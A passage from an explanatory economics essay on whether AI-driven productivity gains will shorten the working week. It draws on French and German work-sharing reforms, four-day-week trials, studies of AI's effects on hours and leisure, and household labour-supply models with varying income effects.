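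| Effect on firms that had to switch | Whole reform | Shorter week without tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | no change | down 4 percent |
| Total hours worked | down 6 percent | down 9.5 percent |
| Output (value added) | down 1 percent | down 1.6 percent |

Each job the tax cuts saved cost 63 percent of a year's wage. Some smaller firms had already adopted the 35-hour week voluntarily to get the tax cuts, so the table shows the effect of making it compulsory rather than its full effect.

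*The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of the same study, reports that firms hired enough additional higher-skilled workers to make up for the shorter hours, and that those workers' earnings didn't change. Lower-skilled workers lost both jobs and earnings. Work-sharing therefore created jobs for the people who were probably least at risk of unemployment.

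### Germany's shorter standard week

German unions negotiated shorter hours industry by industry. After a long strike in 1984, the metalworkers' union won a 38.5-hour week from 1985, and the standard week fell to 35 hours in 1995. Industries cut their hours at different times and usually agreed on later cuts in advance, so Hunt could compare workers whose standard week had fallen with workers whose had not.

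Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, found that actual hours fell almost as much as standard hours. For each hour cut, the hourly wage rose 2 to 2.4 percent relative to other industries, close to the 2.5 percent needed to keep weekly pay the same. She concluded that the cuts may have reduced employment between 1984 and 1994. The paper's 1996 draft, which covered only 1984 to 1989, found that each hour cut raised employment by 0.3 to 0.7 percent but lowered total hours by 2 to 3 percent. In both versions, employers replaced few of the lost hours. In the early 2000s, several German companies lengthened the week again to reduce labour costs, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours*.

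Hunt also found that when a man's working week fell by an hour, his partner, if she had a job, cut hers by about 13 minutes. His weekly pay had hardly changed, so she probably wasn't working less because the couple was richer. A likelier explanation is that people value time off more when they can spend it together.

Other countries had similar results. Garnero's *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* examines five European national reforms between 1995 and 2007. In the industries most affected, hours fell and hourly pay rose, but employment didn't increase.

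These reforms are evidence against the idea that any cut in hours creates a matching number of jobs. They are weaker evidence about sharing work after a large productivity gain, because France and Germany raised hourly labour costs without first raising hourly output. If its workers had already been producing 11.4 percent more an hour, a French firm could have paid 39 hours' wages for 35 hours without raising its labour cost per unit of output. Baker's proposal for a shorter working year relies on a gain of this kind. The difficulty is then persuading employers to use the gain to shorten hours.

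### Trials of the four-day week

Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for seven years, describes a trial that the non-profit 4 Day Week Global ran. More than 900 workers at 33 businesses worked four days a week for six months on full pay. Of these workers, 97 percent wanted to continue, and no firm planned to go back. Among firms that supplied figures, revenue rose 8 percent during the trial and was 38 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier.

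These firms volunteered for the four-day week and were not randomly assigned to it. Firms that expect it to cause trouble are unlikely to sign up, and most firms don't grow by 38 percent in a year. The trial shows that some employers can make a shorter week work, but not how an average employer would fare. A hospital ward or a shop that has to stay open can't fit five days of work into four just by shortening meetings.

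Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40 percent rise in productivity after it tried a four-day week. It also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which did not require a shorter week.

The answers about pay are more useful for judging how much people value the time off. To return to five days, 42 percent of the workers would want a raise of 26 to 50 percent, and 13 percent said no amount would be enough. Going from four days to five means working 25 percent longer, so the first group wanted roughly one to two times their current hourly rate for the extra day. The question was hypothetical, and the workers had just had six months of Fridays off, but their answers suggest that many employees would choose shorter hours if employers offered them.

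### Would employers pass on the time?

In 2026, the disagreement is mostly about whether employers would offer shorter hours. With the ν of 0.2 from the long-run trends, people would choose Dimon's three-and-a-half-day week over five days once real wages had risen about sixfold. Reaching that level in forty years would take wage growth of about 4.6 percent a year, twice the recent rate of American productivity growth. Gates's two-day week would take a roughly hundredfold rise in wages. Dimon's forecast is therefore plausible if AI speeds up growth a lot. Gates's would require a much larger gain or a much stronger taste for leisure than people have shown so far.

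Schawbel expects firms to use the time saved to produce more. He notes that the average American work week shrank only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today, even though the personal computer, the internet and cloud computing arrived in that time. Output per hour rose about fivefold over the same period, so at that rate a tenfold gain would shorten a 40-hour week to about 34 hours. He also cites Mark Dixon, head of the office-space company IWG, who argues that businesses with rising costs can't afford to pay the same wages for less time.

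Jericho (2026), chief economist of the Australia Institute think tank, is just as sceptical in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*. He mocks Bezos's suggestion that some people will be able to support a family on three days' work. He argues that AI companies have invested so much that the technology has to replace workers to pay off, and he expects the gains to go to profits. In Australia, productivity grew 43 percent and real hourly pay 41 percent in the twenty years before 1991. Since then, productivity has grown 56 percent and real hourly pay 42 percent.

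Workers lost out because pay rose less than productivity, but that can't be the main reason the work week didn't shrink. With pay 42 percent higher, someone who worked 40 hours a week in 1991 could now buy the same things by working 28. If pay had kept up with productivity, it would take about 26.

To see the employer's incentives, suppose an office has 100 staff who each earn $1,000 a week, productivity rises by 25 percent, and no time goes to meetings.

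| What the office does with the gain | Staff | Hours each | Output | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before the gain) | 100 | 40 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Produces more | 100 | 40 | 125 | $100,000 |
| Shortens the week at full pay | 100 | 32 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Shortens the week at the same hourly pay | 100 | 32 | 100 | $80,000 |
| Lays people off | 80 | 40 | 100 | $80,000 |

If customers will buy the extra output at close to the old price, the employer does best by producing more, as Schawbel expects. If they won't, the employer can save $20,000 a week by laying people off or by cutting hours at the same hourly rate. Shortening the week at full pay saves nothing, so an employer has little reason to offer it unless staff are hard to replace, a union insists or the law requires it. Bezos expects AI to cause labour shortages, which would give workers the power to ask for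 time off. If AI instead replaces many workers, as Jericho expects, workers will have less bargaining power.

### The same fall in hours, shared or not

The last two rows of the table have the same wage bill, and in both, total hours fall by a fifth. With a shorter week, 100 people each lose $200 a week and gain a day off. With layoffs, 20 people lose their jobs and $1,000 a week each, while the other 80 lose nothing. These are smaller versions of Tabarrok's three-day week and mass unemployment.

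Sharing the reduced hours is usually kinder than layoffs, since losing all of one's pay hurts more than five times as much as losing a fifth of it. But employers often prefer layoffs, which save on fixed costs and let them choose whom to keep. Staff who feel their own jobs are safe may also favour layoffs over a pay cut for everyone.

Governments can influence whether firms cut hours or jobs. Under France's long-standing partial unemployment scheme, a firm with too little work can send staff home for some weeks instead of dismissing them, and the state pays part of their benefit. In 1996, 35,000 workplaces used the scheme, but only 5,000 did in 2005, when growth was similarly weak. Askenazy cites evidence that flexible schedules under the 35-hour agreements had partly replaced it.

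Such schemes suit a temporary shortage of work. After a permanent tenfold gain, a firm that kept everyone on shorter hours would have to do so permanently, and its staff would need hourly pay high enough to live on. Sharing would also be harder if AI took over whole occupations, because a laid-off translator can't take some of a nurse's shifts without first training as a nurse.

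## What has AI done to working hours and leisure so far?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have found longer working hours in the United States, unchanged hours in Denmark and more online leisure in American homes. These studies concern small productivity gains, and most of their data end in 2023 or 2024, before AI agents that carry out whole tasks were common. They can't show what a tenfold gain would do, but they are useful evidence on who gets the time that AI saves.

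### American time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which each person reports how they spent one day in 15-minute intervals. The sample includes 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, surveyed between 2004 and 2023. It excludes the technology industry in order to cover people who use AI rather than build it. People in the sample worked an average of 35.2 hours a week and had 55.3 hours of leisure.

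The diaries don't record who uses AI, so Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how closely their tasks match what AI can do. For generative AI, which writes text or makes images, they used an existing ranking that a language model had produced from job descriptions. For the whole period, they had an OpenAI model compare job descriptions with about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents.

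The table compares an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Comparison | Extra work a week in the more exposed occupation |
|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023, by exposure to generative AI | 3.75 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, by exposure to AI patents | 2.25 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, following each occupation as its exposure changed | 1.15 hours |

Between 2022 and 2023, leisure also fell by 3.85 hours a week more in the more exposed occupation. Over the longer period, people in exposed jobs spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time hardly differed. The increase in work after ChatGPT appeared only in occupations with a normal week of under 45 hours.

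Press reports give other numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (Emory Business, 2025), from Jiang's university, says that someone who moves to a job with high AI exposure works 3.5 hours longer. But each person answers the survey only once, so it can't show how hours change when someone switches jobs. The 3.75 hours in the December 2025 draft is a difference between occupations.

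That is more than a tenth of the average working week, a very large change for one year. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If a third of people in the more exposed occupation used it and nobody else's hours changed, each user would have had to add about 11 hours a week. Something else may have affected hours in office jobs that year, though Jiang and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or state.

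The results for 2004 to 2023 are less surprising in size, but they are weaker evidence about today's AI. The patents counted as AI include Microsoft's auto-completion and Apple's touch-screen gestures, so part of the result probably reflects computers and smartphones in general.

### Why AI might lengthen the working day

Jiang and colleagues test three explanations. One is that AI complements workers by making each hour of their work more productive, which strengthens the substitution effect. In occupations that AI mostly helps rather than replaces, people worked 2.8 hours a week longer and earned higher hourly wages. The simplest version of their model has no income effect, the same assumption that produced the 126-hour week after a tenfold raise.

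Another explanation is monitoring. If software lets an employer measure more accurately how hard people work, the employer can tie pay more closely to effort, and people put in more. Many employers adopted such software when the pandemic sent office staff home in 2020. Jiang and colleagues studied 65 occupations that people could do remotely and found that weekly hours rose by 2.2 more where AI was better suited to monitoring the work. Self-employed people in the same survey, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such effect, which is good evidence for the explanation.

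The last explanation is that workers have too little bargaining power to claim much of the gain, which leaves the income effect weak. Hours rose less where workers were in a stronger position. Where employers had the most trouble keeping skilled staff, the increase was 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the average increase. Where more employers competed for the same workers, it was only 0.75 hours smaller. Competition for customers may matter too, because it pushes firms to pass the gain on as lower prices, which leaves less to share with staff.

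Employees in jobs more exposed to AI also rated their employers 0.026 points lower on the review site Glassdoor, on a five-point scale. The difference is tiny, but one would not expect lower ratings if AI had made their working lives easier.

### Danish pay records

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers to find out who used AI. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, teachers, accountants and journalists, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the replies to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

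"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (Humlum and Vestergaard) found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Even daily users earned and worked about as much as they would have otherwise. Users did earn 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. Studies that find higher wages in AI-exposed jobs may therefore be crediting AI with a gap that was already there.

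An earlier draft, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reports that AI users estimated they saved 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. Only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached them as higher pay.

The pay records rule out the 2.8 percent fall in recorded hours that would have followed if users had taken all the saved time off. We wouldn't have expected so large a fall from the historical trend. If the whole gain had reached users as a 2.8 percent raise, then with an hours parameter (ν) of 0.2 they would have shortened their week by about 13 minutes, too little for the study to detect. Since hardly any of the gain reached their pay, they had almost no reason to cut their hours.

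Most of the saved time went into more work. In the survey, 85 percent of users said they spent it on other tasks, about 30 percent on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent on more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created entirely new tasks for about 8 percent of users, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted the tools. Many of these tasks consist of checking what the AI has written. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of AI, largely from watching for and dealing with pupils' use of it. In an experiment described in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, cut the time people spent on email but didn't change how many tasks they did or which ones.

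Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time that AI saved them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,512 workers conducted for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, though about half saw little or no change. Users who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as on-the-job leisure, which means breaks and idle time during working hours. However, users' on-the-job leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points as a share of the working day, so some of the saved time probably went elsewhere. This leisure gives workers some benefit but does not shorten their official hours.

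Workers' own estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

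The American and Danish results could both be right. Official records can miss unpaid evening work that a diary would include, and bargaining power may differ between the two countries. I also expect some disagreement between studies that measure exposure and studies that measure use. Still, the Danish evidence is stronger because it covers the same people over time and separates users from non-users. Together, the exposed occupations in Denmark also kept a steady 20 percent of all hours worked.

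### More leisure on the home computer

At home, people may be keeping more of the time AI saves them. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from Comscore, which tracks browsing on the home computers of people who agree to it. The records cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and the main estimates use 42,886 of them.

Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who has just lost her job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time online for reasons unrelated to AI. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that made some households more likely to try ChatGPT but didn't otherwise affect how their browsing changed. They used households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent much of their time on sites such as Wikipedia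 or the study site Quizlet, whose uses overlap heavily with ChatGPT's, had more to gain from it than households that mostly used Facebook or Netflix.

They then compared 2024 with 2022 among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area. A household with one standard deviation more exposure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. Under the method's assumption that the extra adopters account for the whole 4 percent, their leisure browsing must have grown about 4.5-fold. Time on productive sites, such as those for education, job hunting and shopping, did not change.

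The estimate that ChatGPT roughly doubled efficiency comes from a model, because the records don't show how much people got done. When households spend more time online for other reasons, such as wet weather, productive browsing normally grows about two-thirds as fast as leisure browsing. A 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing should therefore have come with almost a threefold rise in productive browsing. Because productive browsing didn't rise, Blank and colleagues infer that people were getting more done in the same time, and they estimate the efficiency gain at 76 to 176 percent. People mostly visited productive sites in the half-hours when they used ChatGPT, which fits this account.

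The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 4.5-fold rise is about 1.1-fold to 18-fold. The records also leave out phones, and some households counted as non-users probably used ChatGPT on one. If so, the extra leisure is spread over more households and the effect on each is smaller.

The records also don't cover anything people do offline. Adopters' total browsing rose about 3.5-fold while their productive browsing stayed the same, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something other than productive time on the same computer. It might have replaced chores, but if it replaced television or scrolling on a phone, total leisure didn't rise.

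### Why chores may differ from paid work

Suppose a woman spends four hours a week on online errands, such as comparing insurance policies, and ChatGPT doubles her speed. She needs only one policy, so she finishes in two hours and has two hours free. If she did the same work for an insurance broker, the broker could give her twice as many customers.

When someone uses AI for errands at home, nobody else can claim the time she saves, because she is the worker, boss and customer. She needs only so many errands done, just as people wanted little more cloth once their closets were full. Her hourly pay hasn't changed, so the gain is more like a dividend than a raise.

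The reasoning behind the four-hour week therefore applies better to errands than to jobs. But chatbots can do only a small part of household chores, because most of that work is physical. People in the American time diaries spent 15.9 hours a week on housework, cooking, shopping and similar chores.

### Engineers at the AI companies

The companies that build AI are an extreme case, because their staff can use the newest systems first. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the amount of code measured output and the engineers had taken the whole gain as free time, a 40-hour week would have shrunk to less than an hour.

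Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They're Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026) summarises BBC reporting in which staff at leading AI companies say that higher productivity has brought longer hours and more pressure. One of them is an anonymous employee who left OpenAI in 2025. A few such accounts don't show average working hours, and people with ordinary hours are less likely to talk to reporters.

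Long hours would make sense for these engineers, though, if they expect AI to be able to do their jobs soon and end their high pay. Their employers are also racing each other. But longer hours explain little of the increase in code. Going from 40 hours a week to 90 would multiply the amount of code by 2.25, and the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from AI.

With 45 times as much code, the company still achieves less than 45 times as much. Imas points out that faster coding doesn't shorten meetings or the wait for colleagues to review the code, so these limit the overall gain.

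The measured gain also depends on what one counts. Imas describes three trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI tool saved 14 percent more batches of changes, submitted 26 percent more finished changes for review, and made 38 percent more attempts to build the program, though a smaller share of those attempts succeeded.

As code gets cheaper, people also use it for less valuable things, as they did when light got cheaper. An engineer might now have AI write a program to use only once, which nobody would have paid for in 2024. Something similar has happened to books. Imas cites research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers may still have gained, because many categories had more good books as well as more bad ones.

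Sales per hour worked or the speed of research would be better measures for an AI company than the amount of code it produces. AI may well be improving both, and the head of Google DeepMind credits it with part of his laboratory's progress, but we can't work out the size of the improvement from a count of code.

### How far the United States is from a tenfold gain

On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of the past year's growth in American output per hour from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. It also lowered its estimates of the labour share for the quarter, from 53.0 to 52.7 percent, and of the year's growth in real hourly pay, from 1.0 to 0.7 percent.

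Productivity grew much faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Output rose while total hours stayed the same. But Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent (average from 2007 to 2019) | 155 |
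| 2.4 percent (year to the third quarter of 2026) | 97 |
| 4.9 percent (third quarter of 2026 alone) | 48 |
| 26 percent | 10 |

At the past year's rate of productivity growth, the country would reach a tenfold gain in the 2120s. Reaching it within ten years would require growth about eleven times as fast.

Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth is due to AI. Imas reports that Jason Furman, who used to doubt that AI was showing up in the national figures, now thinks it may be. But Imas also cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 80 percent of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The newest AI agents arrived too recently for the national figures or the survey to show much about their effects.

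Americans as a whole are not working less. Since the end of 2019, total hours in these businesses have grown by 0.4 percent a year. Even if people were responding to higher pay as they have in the past, their hours would change very little in one year. With a ν of 0.2, a raise of 2.4 percent would take about 11 minutes off a 40-hour week. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent, which would take off about three minutes.

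## What happens when all these effects act together?

A real tenfold gain would bring all of these effects at once. Some work would speed up more than other work, part of the gain would go to owners, and people would choose between more leisure and more consumption according to their tastes. An example with a single worker can show how much each effect matters.

She works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, has no other income and spends the full $800. Her tastes follow the MaCurdy function with a consumption curvature (σ) of 1.75 and a Frisch elasticity (θ) of 0.5. Boppart, Krusell and Jonna Olsson used almost the same values, 1.7 and 0.5, in a 2017 model of American working hours since 1960.

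### One worker, four outcomes

She stops working when the pay for another hour is worth as much to her as the hour costs. If her wage (w), consumption (c) and hours (h) are all measured relative to where they started, so that each begins at 1, the rule is

w × c^(−1.75) = h²

Suppose first that all work becomes ten times as productive and the whole gain reaches her as pay. Her wage is 10 and her consumption is 10 × h, so

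10 × (10 × h)^(−1.75) = h², which gives h^3.75 = 10^(−0.75) and h = 0.63

She works 25 hours.

If only half the economy speeds up, as in the example of shirts and haircuts, and the elasticity of substitution (η) is 0.5, the real wage rises to 2.31 times its original level. The same steps give h^3.75 = 2.31^(−0.75), so h is 0.85, or 34 hours a week.

Suppose machines do nearly everything, her wage stays at $20, and everyone gets an equal dividend large enough to raise consumption tenfold. Then h² = 10^(−1.75), so h is 0.13, or a little over five hours. She earns about $107 from work and receives about $7,890 from the dividend.

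Finally, suppose automation halves her wage and she owns nothing. Then h^3.75 = 0.5^(−0.75), so h is 1.15, or 46 hours. She works more even though each hour pays half as much, because she is so much poorer that an extra dollar is worth 2.6 times as much to her.

| What happens | Hourly wage, at the old prices | Hours a week | Consumption a week | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain everywhere, paid as wages | $200 | 25 | $5,050 | 6.3 times |
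| Tenfold gain in half the economy, paid as wages | $46 | 34 | $1,560 | 1.95 times |
| Wage unchanged, equal dividends | $20 | 5 | $8,000 | 10 times |
| Wage halved, no dividend | $10 | 46 | $460 | 0.57 times |

Her hours fall almost to a tenth of what they were only when she gets the dividend, and her consumption then rises tenfold. She does not work a tenth of the hours and consume the same amount as before in any of these cases.

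The dividend case also requires much more than a tenfold gain in labour productivity, because output per hour would have to rise 75-fold for everyone to consume ten times as much while working about an eighth of the hours. If output per hour rose tenfold, with wages unchanged and the rest of the output shared equally, people would work about 14 hours a week and consume 3.4 times as much. If half of the output went to wages and half to dividends, they would work 21 hours and consume 5.2 times as much. With these tastes, a tenfold gain across the whole economy that everyone shares would therefore lead to a working week of 14 to 25 hours, with shorter weeks when more of the gain arrives as dividends.

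Average hours can also hide who has gained. If nine people in ten had their wages halved and the tenth lived mainly on dividends and worked five hours, the average week would be about 42 hours. National statistics would show almost no change in working time, although most people would be poorer and working longer.

These cases are illustrations and leave out two of the effects that would matter in practice. The first is demand. When the wage halves, owners have to buy or invest whatever the workers can't afford, or employers would not offer all 46 hours. The second is the rules about working hours. Few employers would hire someone for five hours a week if three of those hours went on training and meetings.

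### How much depends on σ

The results also depend heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a σ of 1, she still works 40 hours after the tenfold raise. With a σ of 0.6, the rule becomes h^2.6 = 10^0.4, so she works 57 hours and consumes 14 times as much as before.

| What happens | Hours if σ is 0.6 | Hours if σ is 1 | Hours if σ is 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain everywhere, paid as wages | 57 | 40 | 25 |
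| Tenfold gain in half the economy, paid as wages | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Wage unchanged, equal dividends | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Wage halved, no dividend | 36 | 40 | 46 |

When the gain or loss comes through wages, σ determines whether people work more or less. A dividend shortens the working week at any σ above 0. A productivity gain would therefore shorten hours only if σ is above 1 or the gain reaches people as something other than pay.

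### A model of the whole economy

Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang set σ to 0.6 in the main scenario of *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, in which wages, prices, working hours and the number of businesses all respond to AI and to one another. Both economists work at micro1, and Esposito also works at Northeastern University. micro1 recruits people to help train AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the view that AI creates paid work. This doesn't change the results, but it is a reason to look carefully at the assumptions they chose.

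In the model, one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the firms and computers. It chooses its hours by the same kind of stopping rule as the worker above, with θ again 0.5. Firms use AI for a task when the computing, checking and correcting cost less than paying a person. At the start, AI does a fifth of the tasks, and each of these still takes a fifth of the human time it used to.

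AI also makes it easier to start new products. A founder first has to develop the product, and some projects fail. Once a product is on sale, it needs hired workers. Esposito and Zhang count founders' unpaid time separately, so "hired hours" means paid work only.

They then make AI's use of computing power 50 percent more efficient and cut part of the effort of starting a project by 25 percent. They chose these numbers for the experiment rather than estimating them. After 15 years, real wages are about 4.5 percent higher and consumption about 6.5 percent higher. These gains are far below tenfold, so the model is more useful for the timing and direction of the change in hours than for its size.

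### Sudden and gradual gains

Much depends on how quickly firms can sell more. If AI halves the labour that a software company needs for customer support, the company needs fewer hours until it finds more customers. When Esposito and Zhang assume that firms can expand at once, hired hours barely fall. In their more realistic version, existing products close about a fifth of the gap to their new ideal size each year.

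| Scenario | σ | Largest fall in hired hours | Hours back to the old level | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, firms expand at once | 0.6 | 0.07 percent | after 4 years | up 0.27 percent |
| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 0.6 | 4.58 percent | after 3 years | up 0.32 percent |
| Gain spread over seven years, firms expand slowly | 0.6 | 0.23 percent | after 7 years | up 0.32 percent |
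| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 0 | 4.55 percent | after 1 year | up 2.38 percent |
| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 1 | 4.59 percent | not within 25 years | down 0.52 percent |

A sudden gain cuts hired hours about twenty times as much as the same gain spread over seven years. A gradual gain gives firms time to find customers and founders time to launch products while the labour savings are still arriving. After 15 years in the gradual scenario, work on products that existed before the gain has fallen by 1.80 percent of the original hours, and later products have added 2.12 percent.

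The household chooses the sudden fall in working time, so it isn't unemployment. It can always work as much as it likes at the going wage, but the real wage drops by 9.2 percent at first, and it chooses to work less. The worker whose wage halved worked longer because she had no other income and had to make up for the loss. The household in the model also owns the firms, which gain from lower wages. Its consumption hardly changes, so the main effect of the lower wage is that the household gives up less pay when it takes time off. If workers and owners were separate, the same fall in wages could make workers try to work more.

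The size of the initial fall in hours hardly depends on σ, but whether hours end up higher or lower in the long run does. In the σ = 1 scenario, hours end up lower, even though a σ of 1 would leave them unchanged if the whole gain came as wages. The household's consumption rises by 5.5 percent and its wage by only 4.4 percent, because part of the gain comes as profits and other income from ownership, which works like a dividend. For the same reason, hours are already slightly lower after 15 years at a σ of 0.75 in the version where firms expand at once.

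Esposito and Zhang don't try values of σ above 1. Extending the pattern in their results to a σ of 1.75 gives a fall in hours of about 1.6 percent after 15 years, whereas their main result is a rise. This is only a rough extrapolation.

Their results also leave out ordinary economic growth, because they compare each scenario with an economy in which nothing changes. Boppart and Krusell use a 0.4 percent annual fall in hours as a rough long-run average. At that rate, hours would drop by about 6 percent in 15 years, nearly twenty times the increase from AI in the main scenario.

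### What job figures show up to early 2026

Esposito and Zhang compare the model with official American data on jobs gained and lost at business sites in 72 industries. The comparison runs from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to the first quarter of 2026. In the typical industry, sites that were already open lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, while new sites added 16.2 percent.

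If AI were already replacing many workers, industries whose tasks suit language models should have lost more jobs. They lost slightly more at existing sites, by 1.1 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, but the standard error is 1.9. New sites created about as many jobs in exposed industries as elsewhere.

These figures fit the gradual scenario, in which the fall would be too small to see, but they also fit AI having had no effect on employment, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. They don't rule out a fairly large effect either, since with a standard error of 1.9 the loss could be more than four points. The clearest conclusion is that employment across the whole economy did not suddenly fall by 4.6 percent, though the recovery from the pandemic makes even that comparison imprecise. Because the data count jobs, they also wouldn't show any change in how long each employee works.

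Evidence from new businesses is more suggestive. Two 2026 working papers that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can help most with starting one. Official figures may be slow to record the resulting work. If new activity reached the payroll statistics one to three years late, the 0.23 percent dip in the gradual scenario would look like 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery would seem to take 8 to 12 years instead of seven.

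Some of the new activity may never appear in those statistics. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't show whether AI played a role. But they are a reason not to assume that a fall in paid employment means a rise in leisure.

### Windfalls and the long historical fall in hours

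Esposito and Zhang base their σ of 0.6 on the studies of lottery winners. The Swedish winners earned about 10 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, and the American winners about 50 cents less. With a θ of 0.5, a σ of 0.6 implies a cut of 23 cents, which lies between the two.

This choice conflicts with the historical record, because higher wages shorten hours only if σ is above 1. If British wages had kept pace with the 10.8-fold rise in output per hour between 1870 and 1998, a σ of 0.6 would have lengthened the average working year from 2,984 hours to about 4,300, or 83 hours a week. It actually fell to 1,489 hours. A σ of 1.75 correctly predicts a fall, but only to about 1,850 hours.

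The lottery studies and the historical record can be compared directly, because in the MaCurdy function the hours parameter (ν) is tied to the response to a windfall:

ν = cut in earnings per dollar of windfall × (1 − 1/σ)

Since 1 − 1/σ is always less than 1, ν must be smaller than the windfall response. If people cut their earnings by only 10 cents per dollar of windfall, as in Sweden, ν is below 0.1, which is too low to match the 0.2 from the long-run trends. If they cut their earnings by 50 cents, as in the United States, a ν of 0.2 is possible with a σ of 1.67 and a θ of 0.6. These values are close to the ones used for the worker at the start.

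The American lottery results therefore agree well with history, but the Swedish ones don't. Esposito and Zhang chose a value between the two countries' results, which implies tastes that make people work longer as wages rise. That might be reasonable for a few years after a small productivity gain, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a tenfold one. The conflict with the Swedish evidence would be smaller if unions and laws caused much of the historical fall in hours, because tastes would then explain less of it.

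The main historical evidence for a weaker income effect is the postwar United States, where hours per adult stayed roughly flat while wages rose. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson's 2017 model reproduced most of that pattern with a σ of 1.7 by assuming that work was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008. Women's rising hours offset the fall in men's. Because the 5.5 figure was assumed rather than estimated, the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that flat hours are compatible with a strong income effect. When the model runs forward with women's burden held constant, hours fall, and women with young children are the first to leave paid work.

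### Models with no income effect

Some models of AI leave out the income effect. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy, where about half of workers have informal jobs, without the legal protections of formal employment. Formal firms import AI and can use it alongside workers or instead of them. Informal firms use only labour.

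In this model, people choose their hours based only on the real wage, however rich they are. Montes-Rojas and colleagues assumed this so that good economic news would not make people work less, a response they consider unrealistic for emerging economies in the short run.

They then cut the price of AI by 1 percent. If AI complements formal workers, formal and informal employment both grow. If AI replaces formal workers fairly easily, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment grows by several times as much. Workers who lose formal jobs move into informal ones rather than into leisure. Real wages rise in both cases, so total hours rise too.

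The effect of cheaper AI on formal employment depends heavily on how the rest of the economy reacts. If firms' total spending on AI and labour stayed the same, cheaper AI would reduce the demand for workers once the elasticity of substitution between the two passed 1. In the full model, formal employment starts to fall only at about 1.35, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to expand and invest. But if customers want formal and informal goods in nearly fixed proportions, formal employment falls even when AI complements workers. The extra income raises demand for informal services, which then need more workers, and this pushes up wages for everyone.

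Ignoring the income effect matters little for a 1 percent change in the price of AI. But without it, this model's θ of 0.67 implies that a tenfold raise would make someone who works 40 hours a week want to work 186, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

A model's income effect can be weak at first and strong later. Boppart and Krusell discuss a function, proposed by Jaimovich and Rebelo in 2009, in which the burden of work depends partly on the consumption people are used to. People who suddenly get richer are at first almost as willing to work as before, but become less willing as they get used to their new standard of living. Jaimovich and Rebelo designed the function to keep hours constant in the long run, but Boppart and Krusell note that the same device can be used in a model where hours fall.

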